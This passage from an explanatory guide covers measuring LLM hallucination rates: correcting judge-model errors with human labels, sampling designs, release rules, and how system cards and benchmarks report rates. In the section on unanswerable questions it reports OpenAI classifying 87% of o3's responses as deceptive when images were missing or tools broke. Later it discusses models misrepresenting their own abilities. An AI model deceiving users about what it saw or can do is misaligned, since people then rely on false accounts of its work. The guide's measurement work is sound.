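where *f* is the flag rate on *n* answers, *r* is the corrected rate, *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, and the calibration set has *m*ₛ sound and *m*ₕ hallucinated answers. With their adjustments for small samples, the 400 labels give an interval of about 1.0% to 7.2%. The Wilson interval from the same labels without the judge is 2.5% to 6.4%.

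Lee and colleagues also worked out when their correction gives a better estimate than the same human labels would give on their own. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can check unlimited answers, both need to exceed about 85% when half of the answers are bad. When 4% are bad, as with the support assistant, both need to exceed about 96.5%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

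Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges of Arena votes. They used 10% of the votes as human labels, roughly 40 to 50 for each pair of chatbots, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals from the sensitivity-specificity correction were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should. For some combinations of judge and chatbots, intervals from raw verdicts never contained the true value.

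The ranking of the methods changes when a team reuses old labels. If the true rate rises to 10%, the judge's flag rate rises to 12.5%. Plain PPI still subtracts four points, although the judge now overstates the rate by only 2.5. PPI++ does worse because it relies on the old precision of 40%, which has risen to 64%. The sensitivity-specificity correction gives the right answer because it depends only on how often the judge flags hallucinated answers and how often it flags sound ones, whatever the proportion of each. In simulations where Lee and colleagues changed only the share of correct answers, it was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased.

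PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the labels are a random sample of the answers the team wants to measure. The older correction is useful when the hallucination rate may have changed since the labelling, as long as the judge still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before.

### Small calibration sets

Many teams have far fewer than 400 labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, an open-source Python package for small evaluations. The package uses PPI++ to correct judge scores.

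In one demonstration, Arawjo had six judge models score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. The judges' agreement with human raters was "substantial", with a weighted kappa of 0.66. A standard test on the raw judge scores found a highly significant difference between the topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). After evalstats corrected the judge scores using 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random choices of essays to label and got a significant result 5% of the time, which is the intended rate of false findings.

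A judge can have a high agreement score and still lead to false findings. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa meant fewer false findings, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to them about 37% of the time. Even a small bias can look like a real difference between two systems if it affects one more than the other, and with thousands of verdicts, that difference looks certain.

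The package requires at least 15 human labels before it reports a corrected result, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. In the simulations, keeping false findings near 5% without missing real differences was hardest at around 15 labels. Arawjo also cites earlier research in which PPI sometimes did worse than the human labels alone when there were very few labels. One difficulty is that PPI++ has to estimate λ from the same labels, so evalstats makes the estimate less erratic by pulling it towards a more stable value.

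Fifteen labels are far too few for the support assistant. If 4% of its answers contain hallucinations, a random sample of 15 has a 54% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 30 still has a 29% chance. There is also a 42% chance that the judge and the reviewers agree on all 15 answers, in which case PPI makes no correction, as if the judge were perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to such a sample, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them.

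A good judge can stretch a larger set of labels. With *m* human labels among *N* judged answers, PPI++ is about as precise as a human-only sample of

*m* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, ρ² is about 0.29, so 400 labels are worth about 565. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge below 0.2, because the gain is then too small to justify the effort. For yes-or-no verdicts, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. The example judge has a kappa of 0.51, so it helps, but not much.

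Adding judge verdicts improves an estimate little once they greatly outnumber the human labels. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured the quality of search results with 30 human-labelled queries. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, but 3,000 judged queries worked almost as well as 60,000. For the support assistant, judging 5,000 answers instead of 100,000 would raise the standard error of PPI++ only from 0.82 to 0.84 points. Judging every answer is worthwhile if the team wants to find the bad ones, but it isn't necessary for estimating the rate.

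### Choosing which answers to label

In a simple random sample of 400 answers, reviewers spend most of their time on sound answers that the judge also passed. A better plan is to run the judge first, then randomly choose 200 of the 8,000 flagged answers and 200 of the 92,000 unflagged ones. The reviewers should find about 80 hallucinated answers among those flagged and one or two among the others. Suppose they find 80 and 2. Flagged answers make up 8% of the traffic and unflagged ones 92%, so the estimated rate is

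0.08 × 80/200 + 0.92 × 2/200 = 3.2% + 0.9% = 4.1%

This design cuts the standard error from 0.98 points, for 400 random labels without a judge, to about 0.66. A simple random sample would need about 870 labels to match it. At ten minutes per answer, that saves roughly 78 hours of reviewing. To calculate the squared standard error, the team takes each group's share of traffic *w*, its hallucination rate *r* and its number of labels *k*, and adds up

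*w*² *r*(1 − *r*) / *k*

With the true rates of 40% and 0.87%, most of the total comes from the unflagged group, so the ideal split would be about 126 flagged and 274 unflagged answers. That would lower the standard error to 0.62. But the team can't know the ideal split in advance, and an equal split is nearly as good while measuring the judge's precision better.

Without the weights, the judge would seem to have caught 80 of 82 hallucinated answers (98% sensitivity) and passed 198 of 318 sound ones (62% specificity). Scaling each group up to its real size gives about 3,200 caught and 920 missed hallucinations, so sensitivity is 78%. Specificity rises to 95%.

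The number of misses is still very uncertain. Finding 2 hallucinated answers in 200 is compatible with anything from about 250 to 3,300 misses in the week. There is also a 17% chance that the reviewers find none, which would make sensitivity look like 100% even though, by the rule of three, there could still be up to about 1,400 misses. A team that wants to know the judge's sensitivity as well as the overall rate should label more unflagged answers.

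Reviewing only the flagged answers can't reveal the 800 misses. The flagged answers would look the same if the judge had missed none or 8,000, so this review gives the judge's precision, 40%, and a minimum hallucination rate of 3.2%, but no maximum. Testing the judge on known hallucinations from earlier weeks has the same flaw if reviewers found them through the judge's flags. The judge would catch nearly all of them again, so its sensitivity would seem close to perfect.

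As in any spot check, reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, so the team should mix the two groups without marking which is which. The mixed queue also has about 20% bad answers instead of 4%, which may make reviewers less likely to overlook errors.

The team also needs separate labels for improving the judge. If the team reads the judge's mistakes on the 400 answers and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the judge will do better on those answers than on new ones. Arawjo warns that even informal adjustments like this make the correction too small. The simplest remedy is to set aside some labelled answers for writing the prompt and never use them to measure the judge.

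*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws several random subsets of answers and selects for labelling the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full data. Compared with labelling a random subset, this reduced the error in estimates of the correlation between judge and human scores by 18.7% on average. To estimate a hallucination rate, which is a different goal, the team should stick to random selection within each group, so that it knows how much weight to give each answer.

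### When to label again

A team that changes its judge model or judge prompt may not need new human labels. The old labels describe the answers, which haven't changed, so the team can run the new judge on the same answers and recalculate its errors. Fiedler notes that this works for both types of correction. If the team sampled by the old judge's verdicts, it should keep the old weights, because those reflect how likely each answer was to enter the sample. The team needs new labels if it used the old ones to tune the new judge.

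A new version of the assistant is more troublesome because its mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Suppose an update leaves the true rate at 4% but makes the errors subtler, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%. The flag rate falls from 8% to 6.8%, and correcting it with the old sensitivity gives an estimate of 2.4%, so the team would report a large improvement although the true rate hadn't changed. The flag rate can also stay the same when the true rate changes. If the true rate rose to 6.7% as sensitivity fell to 50%, the judge would still flag 8% of answers.

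Fiedler shows how badly this can go wrong, using two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The sensitivity-specificity correction, with one calibration set for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. A shared correction couldn't suit both models because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

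Separate calibration sets help, but they can't fully correct for a judge this poor. PPI++ with separate labels put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true difference. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judge's J did not differ clearly between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A team should therefore label answers from each version it wants to compare, even if the judge seems to treat them alike.

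Correcting each condition's rate separately can leave a comparison undecided. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), doing so shrank the difference between two conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points, so either condition could have had the higher rate.

A change in what people ask can have the same effect as a new assistant. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the same judge was wrong on 2.3% of items from a film catalogue and 21.8% of those from Amazon. Suppose the support company launches a product that accounts for 20% of questions, and the judge raises false alarms on 15% of sound answers about it instead of 5%. If the true rate stays at 4% and sensitivity at 80%, the flag rate rises to 9.9%, and the old correction estimates the true rate at 6.6% instead of 4%.

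Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's errors separately within groups, such as short and long answers, correcting each group's rate and then averaging. The support company could do this by product, weighting each product by its share of the week's questions. If the proportions changed, the company would only need new weights, but the new product would still need its own labels. With few labels per group, the estimates become unstable, so it's better to separate only the groups where the judge behaves very differently.

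Changes to the help pages can also invalidate a calibration set, because the judge may handle the new wording differently. A smaller weekly sample, split between flagged and unflagged answers, would help catch unannounced changes. If the sample included only flagged answers, a fall in precision could mean either that the judge had got worse or that the assistant had got better.

### What correction cannot fix

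Correcting the overall rate doesn't change the judge's verdicts on individual answers. The support team may know that 4% of answers are hallucinated, but 4,800 of its 8,000 flags are still wrong, and it can't tell which 800 hallucinations the judge missed. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled, so the overall rate shifted by only four percentage points, but 24 items still had the wrong verdict. A team that blocks or rewrites flagged answers needs a better judge or a human check.

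Mistakes in the human labels also carry over into the corrected estimate. If the reviewers miss half of the hallucinations in a random sample, regardless of whether the judge flags them, they will label 2% of answers as hallucinated instead of 4%. On average, PPI then gives 8% − (8% − 2%) = 2%. The sensitivity-specificity correction also gives 2%, because the reviewers' misses make some of the judge's correct flags look like false alarms. More labels of the same quality would narrow the interval around 2% without moving the estimate closer to 4%.

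Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in their own labels. Two people independently read the same 80 conversations with the food-ordering assistant, and one found 15 with defects while the other found 9. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and in 7 of those, one reader had missed a real defect. If the judge and the first reviewer both miss a hallucination, it appears in the calibration set as a sound answer. To find such cases, the support team can have a second reviewer check some of the answers that both passed.

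## Testing before release and reading the hallucination rate

With a calibration set, a team can measure the hallucination rate of any answers it has collected. Before release no customers are asking questions yet, so the team has to choose the questions, and its choice strongly affects the result. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with an older model, o3, on several sets of questions:

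| Questions | What OpenAI counted | gpt-5-thinking's error rate compared with o3's |
|---|---|---:|
| LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed accounts | False claims | More than 80% lower |
| Prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing | False claims | 65% lower |
| The same prompts | Responses with a major error | 78% lower |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions, without web browsing | Wrong answers | 13% lower |

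Someone who saw only the first row would expect a far larger improvement than someone who saw only the last.

### Choosing the questions

Most of the support company's test questions should be a random sample of what customers ask. If an assistant is already running, the team can take questions from its logs. For a new one, the team can use old support emails and searches on the help site. It should remove personal details but keep the spelling mistakes, vague wording and follow-up questions. Staff who write test questions tend to name the right plan and borrow the help page's words, which makes the page easier to retrieve. The team should also keep repeated questions, so that if 6% of customers ask about refunds, about 6% of the test is about refunds. It also needs to save the help pages with the questions so that it can test the assistant's next version on the same evidence.

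A random sample will contain few of the rare questions that could do the most damage, so the team should add a separate set of hard cases. These might include a refund request on day 31, two plans with similar names, or a rule that changed last week. Questions with a false premise are also useful, such as "How do I claim my 60-day refund?" *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 80.0% for honesty on false premises, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7%.

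The team should report the hallucination rate on hard questions separately. Suppose the assistant hallucinates on 4% of 800 ordinary questions and 30% of 200 hard ones. The pooled rate is 9.2%, which isn't the rate for either group and would rise if the team added more hard questions.

Unanswerable questions test whether the assistant abstains when it should. The team can easily make them for a grounded assistant by taking real questions and removing the help page that answers them. OpenAI ran a similar test on o3 and gpt-5-thinking by deleting the images from questions about charts. It classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, but only 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. When it broke the browsing tools instead, the rates were 61% and 11%.

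OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure when tools broke or images were missing, so these results may not carry over to other unanswerable questions. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of vague, badly posed or unanswerable questions. Gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3. Newer models can still fail simple tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 77.8% of cases to mention that its search tool was unavailable, while GPT-6 Astra failed in 1.6%.

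An assistant that always abstains would pass all these tests, so the team should also ask the same questions with the help page in place and count how often the assistant still abstains.

Finally, the team has to hide some questions from the people who improve the assistant. Suppose they test ten prompts, each on a different set of 400 questions, and every prompt has a true hallucination rate of 4%. The lowest measured rate will average about 2.5%, just by luck. The effect is smaller but still present if all ten prompts are tested on the same questions, because they tend to fail on the same ones. Setting aside perhaps a third of the questions for release decisions gives the chosen prompt a fair test.

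Hidden questions become less useful too, because each release decision reveals a little about them, so the team should keep adding new ones. New questions also can't have been in the model's training data. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra's training data might have included material from ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100% on that test, but OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports only 39% on a version built from flaws from the previous three months. Some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so prior exposure may explain only part of the difference.

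### Setting a release rule

A team should write its release rule before it sees any results. Suppose the support company wants a response-level hallucination rate below 5%, so it plans to test 400 answers and release the assistant if fewer than 20 are hallucinated. A version with a true rate of 6% would pass this test about 17% of the time. If the team made a trivial change after each failure and tested another 400 answers, that version would have about a 61% chance of passing within five attempts.

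A stricter rule requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 5%. A version with a true rate of exactly 5% would then pass only about 2.5% of the time. But a good version can also fail if the sample is small. With 400 answers, a version with a true rate of 4% would pass only about 12% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,500 answers. A version with a true rate of 3% needs only about 800 for the same chance, because its rate is further from the limit.

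The team may instead want to know whether a new version is better than the current one. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5% when the two versions are equally good (a two-sided 5% test). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power).

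| Current rate | New rate | Answers needed from each version |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 1% | 420 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| 4% | 3.5% | 22,700 |

Telling a 4% hallucination rate from a 3% one takes about 10,600 answers in total, or nearly 1,800 hours of checking at ten minutes per answer. A smaller test can still reveal a large change, but a result of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that the new version is safe. A test with 400 answers from each version would miss a rise from 4% to 6% about three times in four.

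Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose both hallucinate on the same 2% of questions, only the current version does on another 2%, and only the new version does on another 1%. The rates are still 4% and 3%, but the 95% of questions on which neither hallucinates and the 2% on which both do don't affect the difference. About 2,350 questions are then enough to detect it. If the versions' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, the number goes back to about 5,300.

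A judge model saves reviewing time but needs more answers. The judge from the earlier examples, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would flag 8% of the current version's answers and 7.25% of the new one's. Detecting this smaller gap of 0.75 percentage points takes about 19,700 answers per version, which would cost about $34 to judge at the price calculated earlier. The team still needs human labels from both versions to check the judge's errors.

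The rule also has to limit abstentions. Suppose the current version answers every question and hallucinates on 4% of them, while a new version hallucinates on 3% of all questions but abstains on 30%. The new version misleads fewer customers, but 3 in 70 of the answers it gives are hallucinated, or 4.3%, so its answers are no more reliable. Some companies would accept more abstentions in exchange for fewer hallucinations on refund questions, where a wrong answer costs money, but not on questions about how to change a password.

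### How the denominator changes the rate

OpenAI uses SimpleQA to show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to hallucinations. Each question has one right answer, and a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

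The same results produce several different error rates:

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

OpenAI reports the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. This rate is more useful for estimating how often users will receive a false answer, provided that they ask questions similar to those in the test. The share of given answers that are wrong is better for deciding how far to trust an answer. By that measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong more than half the time, even though it often declined to answer.

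*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the company Artificial Analysis. It defines the hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the answer.

This rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini learned the answers to half of the questions it had abstained on. It would now get 48% right, 26% wrong and abstain on 26%. It would give as many wrong answers as before, but its rate by the third measure would rise from 33% to 50%, because there would be fewer questions it didn't know. The rate can also fall when a model gets worse, so it is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

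If a developer publishes all three outcomes, readers can calculate whichever rate they need. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that on a deliberately hard multilingual test, Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly and was "unsure" on 55.2%. If the rest were correct, 27% of its attempted answers were wrong, and its rate by Artificial Analysis's measure would be 18%.

The outcomes can also go into a single score. Artificial Analysis has an index from −100 to 100 that adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives no points for abstentions. A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51 by this method.

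The size of the penalty determines when guessing pays. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *c* points and an abstention scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. That is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess improves a model's expected score, as in OpenAI's example of guessing someone's birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. With a one-point penalty, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident, and with a nine-point penalty, only when it is more than 90% confident. A support company that loses nine times as much from a wrong refund answer as it gains from a right one could use the nine-point penalty to compare versions. OpenAI argues that the main benchmarks need penalties like this because adding a few hallucination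 tests won't help much while hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

### Rates in system cards

For ChatGPT-like prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives only reductions compared with earlier models. Besides the 65% and 78% reductions for gpt-5-thinking, it reports that gpt-5-main's claim-level hallucination rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and its share of responses with a major error was 44% lower.

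Such reductions don't show how common errors were. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. AIgazine, an AI news site, lists actual rates from a later card, for GPT-5.2:

| Model | Claims that were false | Responses with a major error |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking made false claims about 1% of the time on everyday prompts, but OpenAI had measured a 40% error rate for the same model on SimpleQA. SimpleQA is much harder, and OpenAI ran it without web access. It also counts each question as one answer, whereas a ChatGPT response may contain many easy claims.

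The size of an improvement also depends on which model is the baseline. GPT-5.2's claim-level rate was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than GPT-5, the model it replaced.

The hallucination rate can also fall more per claim than per response. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the claim-level rate fell by 47% and the response-level rate by 34%. One possible reason is that the claim-level rate includes minor errors, while the response-level rate counts only major ones. If a developer mostly removes minor errors, the response-level rate will hardly change.

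Longer answers can have the same effect. Suppose 0.8% of the support assistant's claims are hallucinated and its answers have five claims each. If errors are independent, 3.9% of answers contain at least one hallucinated claim. An update then cuts the claim-level rate by a quarter, to 0.6%, but lengthens the answers to seven claims. Customers get more correct information, but the response-level rate rises slightly, to 4.1%.

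When false claims cluster in the same answers, the share of answers with a hallucination can stay the same even though the model makes fewer false claims and its answers are no shorter or longer. If each of the assistant's 4,000 bad answers a week contained two false claims and an update removed one from each, the claim-level rate would halve, but all 4,000 answers would still count as hallucinated. If a developer reports both rates and the average number of claims per response, readers can tell these cases apart.

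Newer cards don't always give results that can be compared with earlier ones. The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card covers only conversations in which users had flagged errors, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI found substantially fewer factual errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In an appendix added on 22 September 2026, it reports similar improvements for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna over their predecessors. Readers can't compare these results with the 0.8% or 5.8% for GPT-5.2 because the questions are different. OpenAI also cautions against comparing its safety scores across cards, since its graders and data sets change.

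### Two very different figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both sources show a large improvement, but Artificial Analysis's rate for Astra is about twelve times OpenAI's.

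The 4.2% probably measures how often the model misrepresents its own abilities, not how often it makes factual errors about the world. OpenAI lists it in a table of alignment results, next to tests of whether the model gets around restrictions. The accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims about the model's abilities. One such claim would be an offer to send an email when the model has no email tool. OpenAI writes that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its abilities, which fits the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that the table and the text refer to the same test, but they most likely do. The figure clearly doesn't match the card's test of flagged conversations, where OpenAI expects high error rates.

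Artificial Analysis measured Astra's 51% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, with the model at its maximum reasoning effort. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. In the rest of those cases, Astra mostly declined to answer. If Astra had hypothetically answered 60% of the questions correctly, its wrong answers would have made up 51% of the other 40%, or about 20% of all questions. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's accuracy was four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Sol would have been right on 56% and wrong on about 40%. Astra would then have given about half as many wrong answers as Sol while also answering more questions correctly.

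A company choosing a model for its support assistant can't use the figure from either the announcement or the benchmark to predict the assistant's hallucination rate. Most questions to the assistant concern the company's own help pages, and neither figure comes from tests on those pages.

OpenAI's figure also changed twice within about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked the changes in archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI first published it shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, then withdrew it for reasons it would not disclose but said were unrelated to the scores. Copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. show 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m., after the announcement had become widely available, shows 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures.

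An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also considered late changes normal before a launch. But a variation of "a few percentage points" is about as large as the 4.2% itself.

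Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores, which help their marketing. They also complained that the system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

Knowing the number of test items would help readers judge the change. With 400 items, the 95% interval around 4.2% would be about 2.6% to 6.6%, and if OpenAI had drawn new items for the second figure, chance could explain a fall to 2%. With 5,000 items, the interval would be about 3.7% to 4.8%, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Both models' figures fell together and then returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like a switch between two set-ups than random variation. Without a published explanation, readers can't tell which set-up was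 closer to what users get.

Chen suggested to Forlini that companies report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI did this for a different set of results when it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice. It added a dated note to the system card attributing the change to a misconfigured evaluation.

### A checklist for published rates

Before relying on a published hallucination rate, a reader should look for these details:

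- Questions: find out whether they are a sample of ordinary use, a set of hard cases or a public benchmark that the model may have seen in training. Rates from different question sets aren't comparable, even for the same model.
- Denominator: check whether the rate is out of claims, responses, attempted questions or questions the model didn't get right. The abstention rate should be there too, and so should the rule for which errors count as major.
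- Grader: look for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, measured against human labels on similar answers. An agreement rate isn't enough when errors are rare.
- Tools allowed: look for web access, supplied documents, reasoning effort and the software around the model. OpenAI's announcement reports each model's best score at any effort. Forlini notes that on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard one.
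- Sample size: look for the number of separate questions. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers but still covers only 100 questions.
- Interval: if the developer gives a sample size but no interval, a reader can calculate one with the Wilson formula, provided that the questions are a random sample. For a comparison between two models, the difference needs its own interval. None of these intervals allows for a biased grader or unrepresentative questions.

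## Explicit feedback through ratings and error reports

Tests before release cover only the questions a team has collected. After release, users ask many others, and some report wrong answers. Users also learn things a reviewer can't look up, such as what happened when they followed an answer's instructions. But few users rate answers, and those who believe a false answer have no reason to report it.

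### Ways to collect feedback

The simplest control is a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down next to each answer. It takes one click, but most people don't use it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google developers use at work. The 372 developers in the sample gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 answers, or 0.6%. About 2% of conversations contained a rating. The researchers attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. All 372 were fairly regular users of an internal tool, so customers using a support assistant may behave differently.

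A thumbs-down also gives no reason. A short menu can separate "factually wrong" from "didn't answer my question", "too long" or "I don't like this policy". Some people will close the menu without choosing, so the software should save the thumbs-down at the first click.

When users can mark the false passage, reviewers know where to look. In the earlier refund example, a customer who highlights "60 days" singles out one of the answer's five claims. However, highlighting is fiddly on a phone, and users can't highlight what the answer left out.

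A written correction can contain the most information, including evidence ("your help page says 30 days"). It also takes the most effort to write and to read, and it may include personal details that the company then has to protect. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much complaints help. Using 1,000 complaints that people had typed into real chats, the study had two models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without it.

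Those percentages are approximate, because a judge model classified the answers as fixed or not, and its judgments agreed only weakly with people's on these chats (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much higher (0.81) in a second test, where the researchers planted the errors and a model generated the complaints. In that test, complaints raised the share of fixed answers from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

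The company can also ask a random share of customers whether the answer they got was correct, which reaches some people who would never have looked for a feedback button. Many will still ignore the question, and those who reply may differ from those who don't, so the team should record the response rate along with the results. Right after the chat, a customer usually can't know whether the refund terms were right. If the company asks a week later, more customers will know, but fewer will reply.

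### Steps between an error and a report

Before a false answer leads to a report, the user has to doubt it, find out the truth and then take the trouble to report it. Suppose that 30% of the customers who get one of the support assistant's 4,000 hallucinated answers doubt it. Half of those find out that it is wrong, and a fifth of those who find out report it:

| Stage | Customers per week |
|---|---:|
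| Received a hallucinated answer | 4,000 |
| Doubted it | 1,200 |
| Found out that it was wrong | 600 |
| Reported it | 120 |

A better form can only increase the share of discovered errors that customers report. Even if customers reported every error they discovered, the company would hear about 600 of the 4,000 errors, or 15%. A survey that every customer answered would have the same limit.

In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% couldn't tell. Some of the 18% may have believed every false answer they got. Among those who had noticed hallucinations, 58% described poor content quality as the main sign, but Sam's email about Cursor's device limit didn't have that problem.

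*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people detect errors when asked to. Each of 560 participants rated nine answers to general questions from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were true, three contained a minor hallucination and three contained a major one.

| Evidence available | True answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
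|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three search results next to the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant had to run a search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without evidence, people rated minor hallucinations only about a third of a point below true answers. Search results helped, but the average rating for minor hallucinations stayed above the middle of the scale, even though the results included a correct answer about nine times in ten. Ordinary users would probably do worse, since nobody asks them to judge accuracy.

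The experiment doesn't show how often people open a source unprompted, because it either showed participants the results or required them to search. A support team can use its own logs to count clicks on source links, although a click doesn't prove that the customer read the page or compared it with the answer.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students mostly reported invented citations and facts. The study suggests that these reports reflect what students can easily verify more than what models most often get wrong. Anyone can search for a cited article and find that it doesn't exist, but a subtle mistake in an unfamiliar subject is hard to recognise.

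The same bias could mislead the support team about its priorities. Suppose half of the 4,000 hallucinated answers give wrong directions through the app's menus and half give wrong refund terms. Customers notice a missing menu item immediately and report 5.5% of those errors, or 110. They report only 0.5% of the refund errors, or 10. Menu errors would make up 11 of every 12 correct reports, although the two kinds of error are equally common and the refund errors probably cost customers more.

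Some errors are never discovered. A customer who hears that the refund period is 60 days and applies on day 45 will discover the error when the company refuses. But a customer who asks on day 20 and hears that annual plans aren't refundable will probably give up. Nothing that happens afterwards contradicts the answer, so the customer loses the money and the company receives no complaint.

Customers may discover an error long after the chat. Jake Moffatt, for instance, complained to Air Canada twelve weeks after his. A company can make late reporting easier by keeping old chats available with a report button. Staff who handle emails, calls and refund disputes should also be able to file a report and attach it to the original answer.

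### High ratings for false answers

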